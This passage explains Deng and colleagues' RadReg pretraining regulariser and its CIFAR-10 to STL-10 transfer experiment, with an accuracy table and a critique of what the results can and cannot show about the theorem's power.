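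These results are all consistent with a transferability assumption with a suitable constant and floor, since models can always do better than the limit it sets. However, they show that a fitted curve is specific to the training method. A developer can use the curve to predict the effect of more computation under that method, but it may not predict how two methods compare.

### The RadReg experiment

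Deng and colleagues' experiment tests a training method suggested by their theorem, but it does not estimate the power. The method is RadReg, the regulariser mentioned earlier, which targets the Rademacher complexity of the heads. During pretraining, it assigns random labels to unlabelled images from the target task and penalises features that let a head fit those labels easily, because a head using such features can also overfit real labels.

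The experiment used masked autoencoders pretrained on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and fine-tuned on 4,096 labelled images from a similar set, STL-10. The comparison methods were no regularisation and an ordinary penalty on large weights. All three methods could use the target images as extra pretraining data. One version of the experiment fine-tuned the whole network, and the other fine-tuned only a linear head.

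| Regularisation during pretraining | Accuracy, whole network fine-tuned | Accuracy, linear head only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 55.3% |
| Penalty on large weights | 70.8% | 55.9% |
| RadReg | 71.5% | 56.8% |

The gains over no regularisation are 0.7 and 1.5 percentage points. Across three fine-tuning runs with different labelled samples, the standard deviations for RadReg and for no regularisation were at most 0.2 points, but these don't include variation between pretraining runs. Deng and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty by its test accuracy, which tends to inflate the accuracy of methods that have a penalty to tune. A tenfold increase in the RadReg penalty's strength reduced the linear head's accuracy from 56.8% to 26.8%.

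Only the linear-head version matches the theorem, which holds the representation fixed while the head trains. But measuring the power would require representations with a range of known pretraining excess losses, each with the best possible head. The experiment compares regularisers at a single pretraining sample size and does not relate accuracy to pretraining loss, so its results would look much the same whether the true power were 1/2 or 1.
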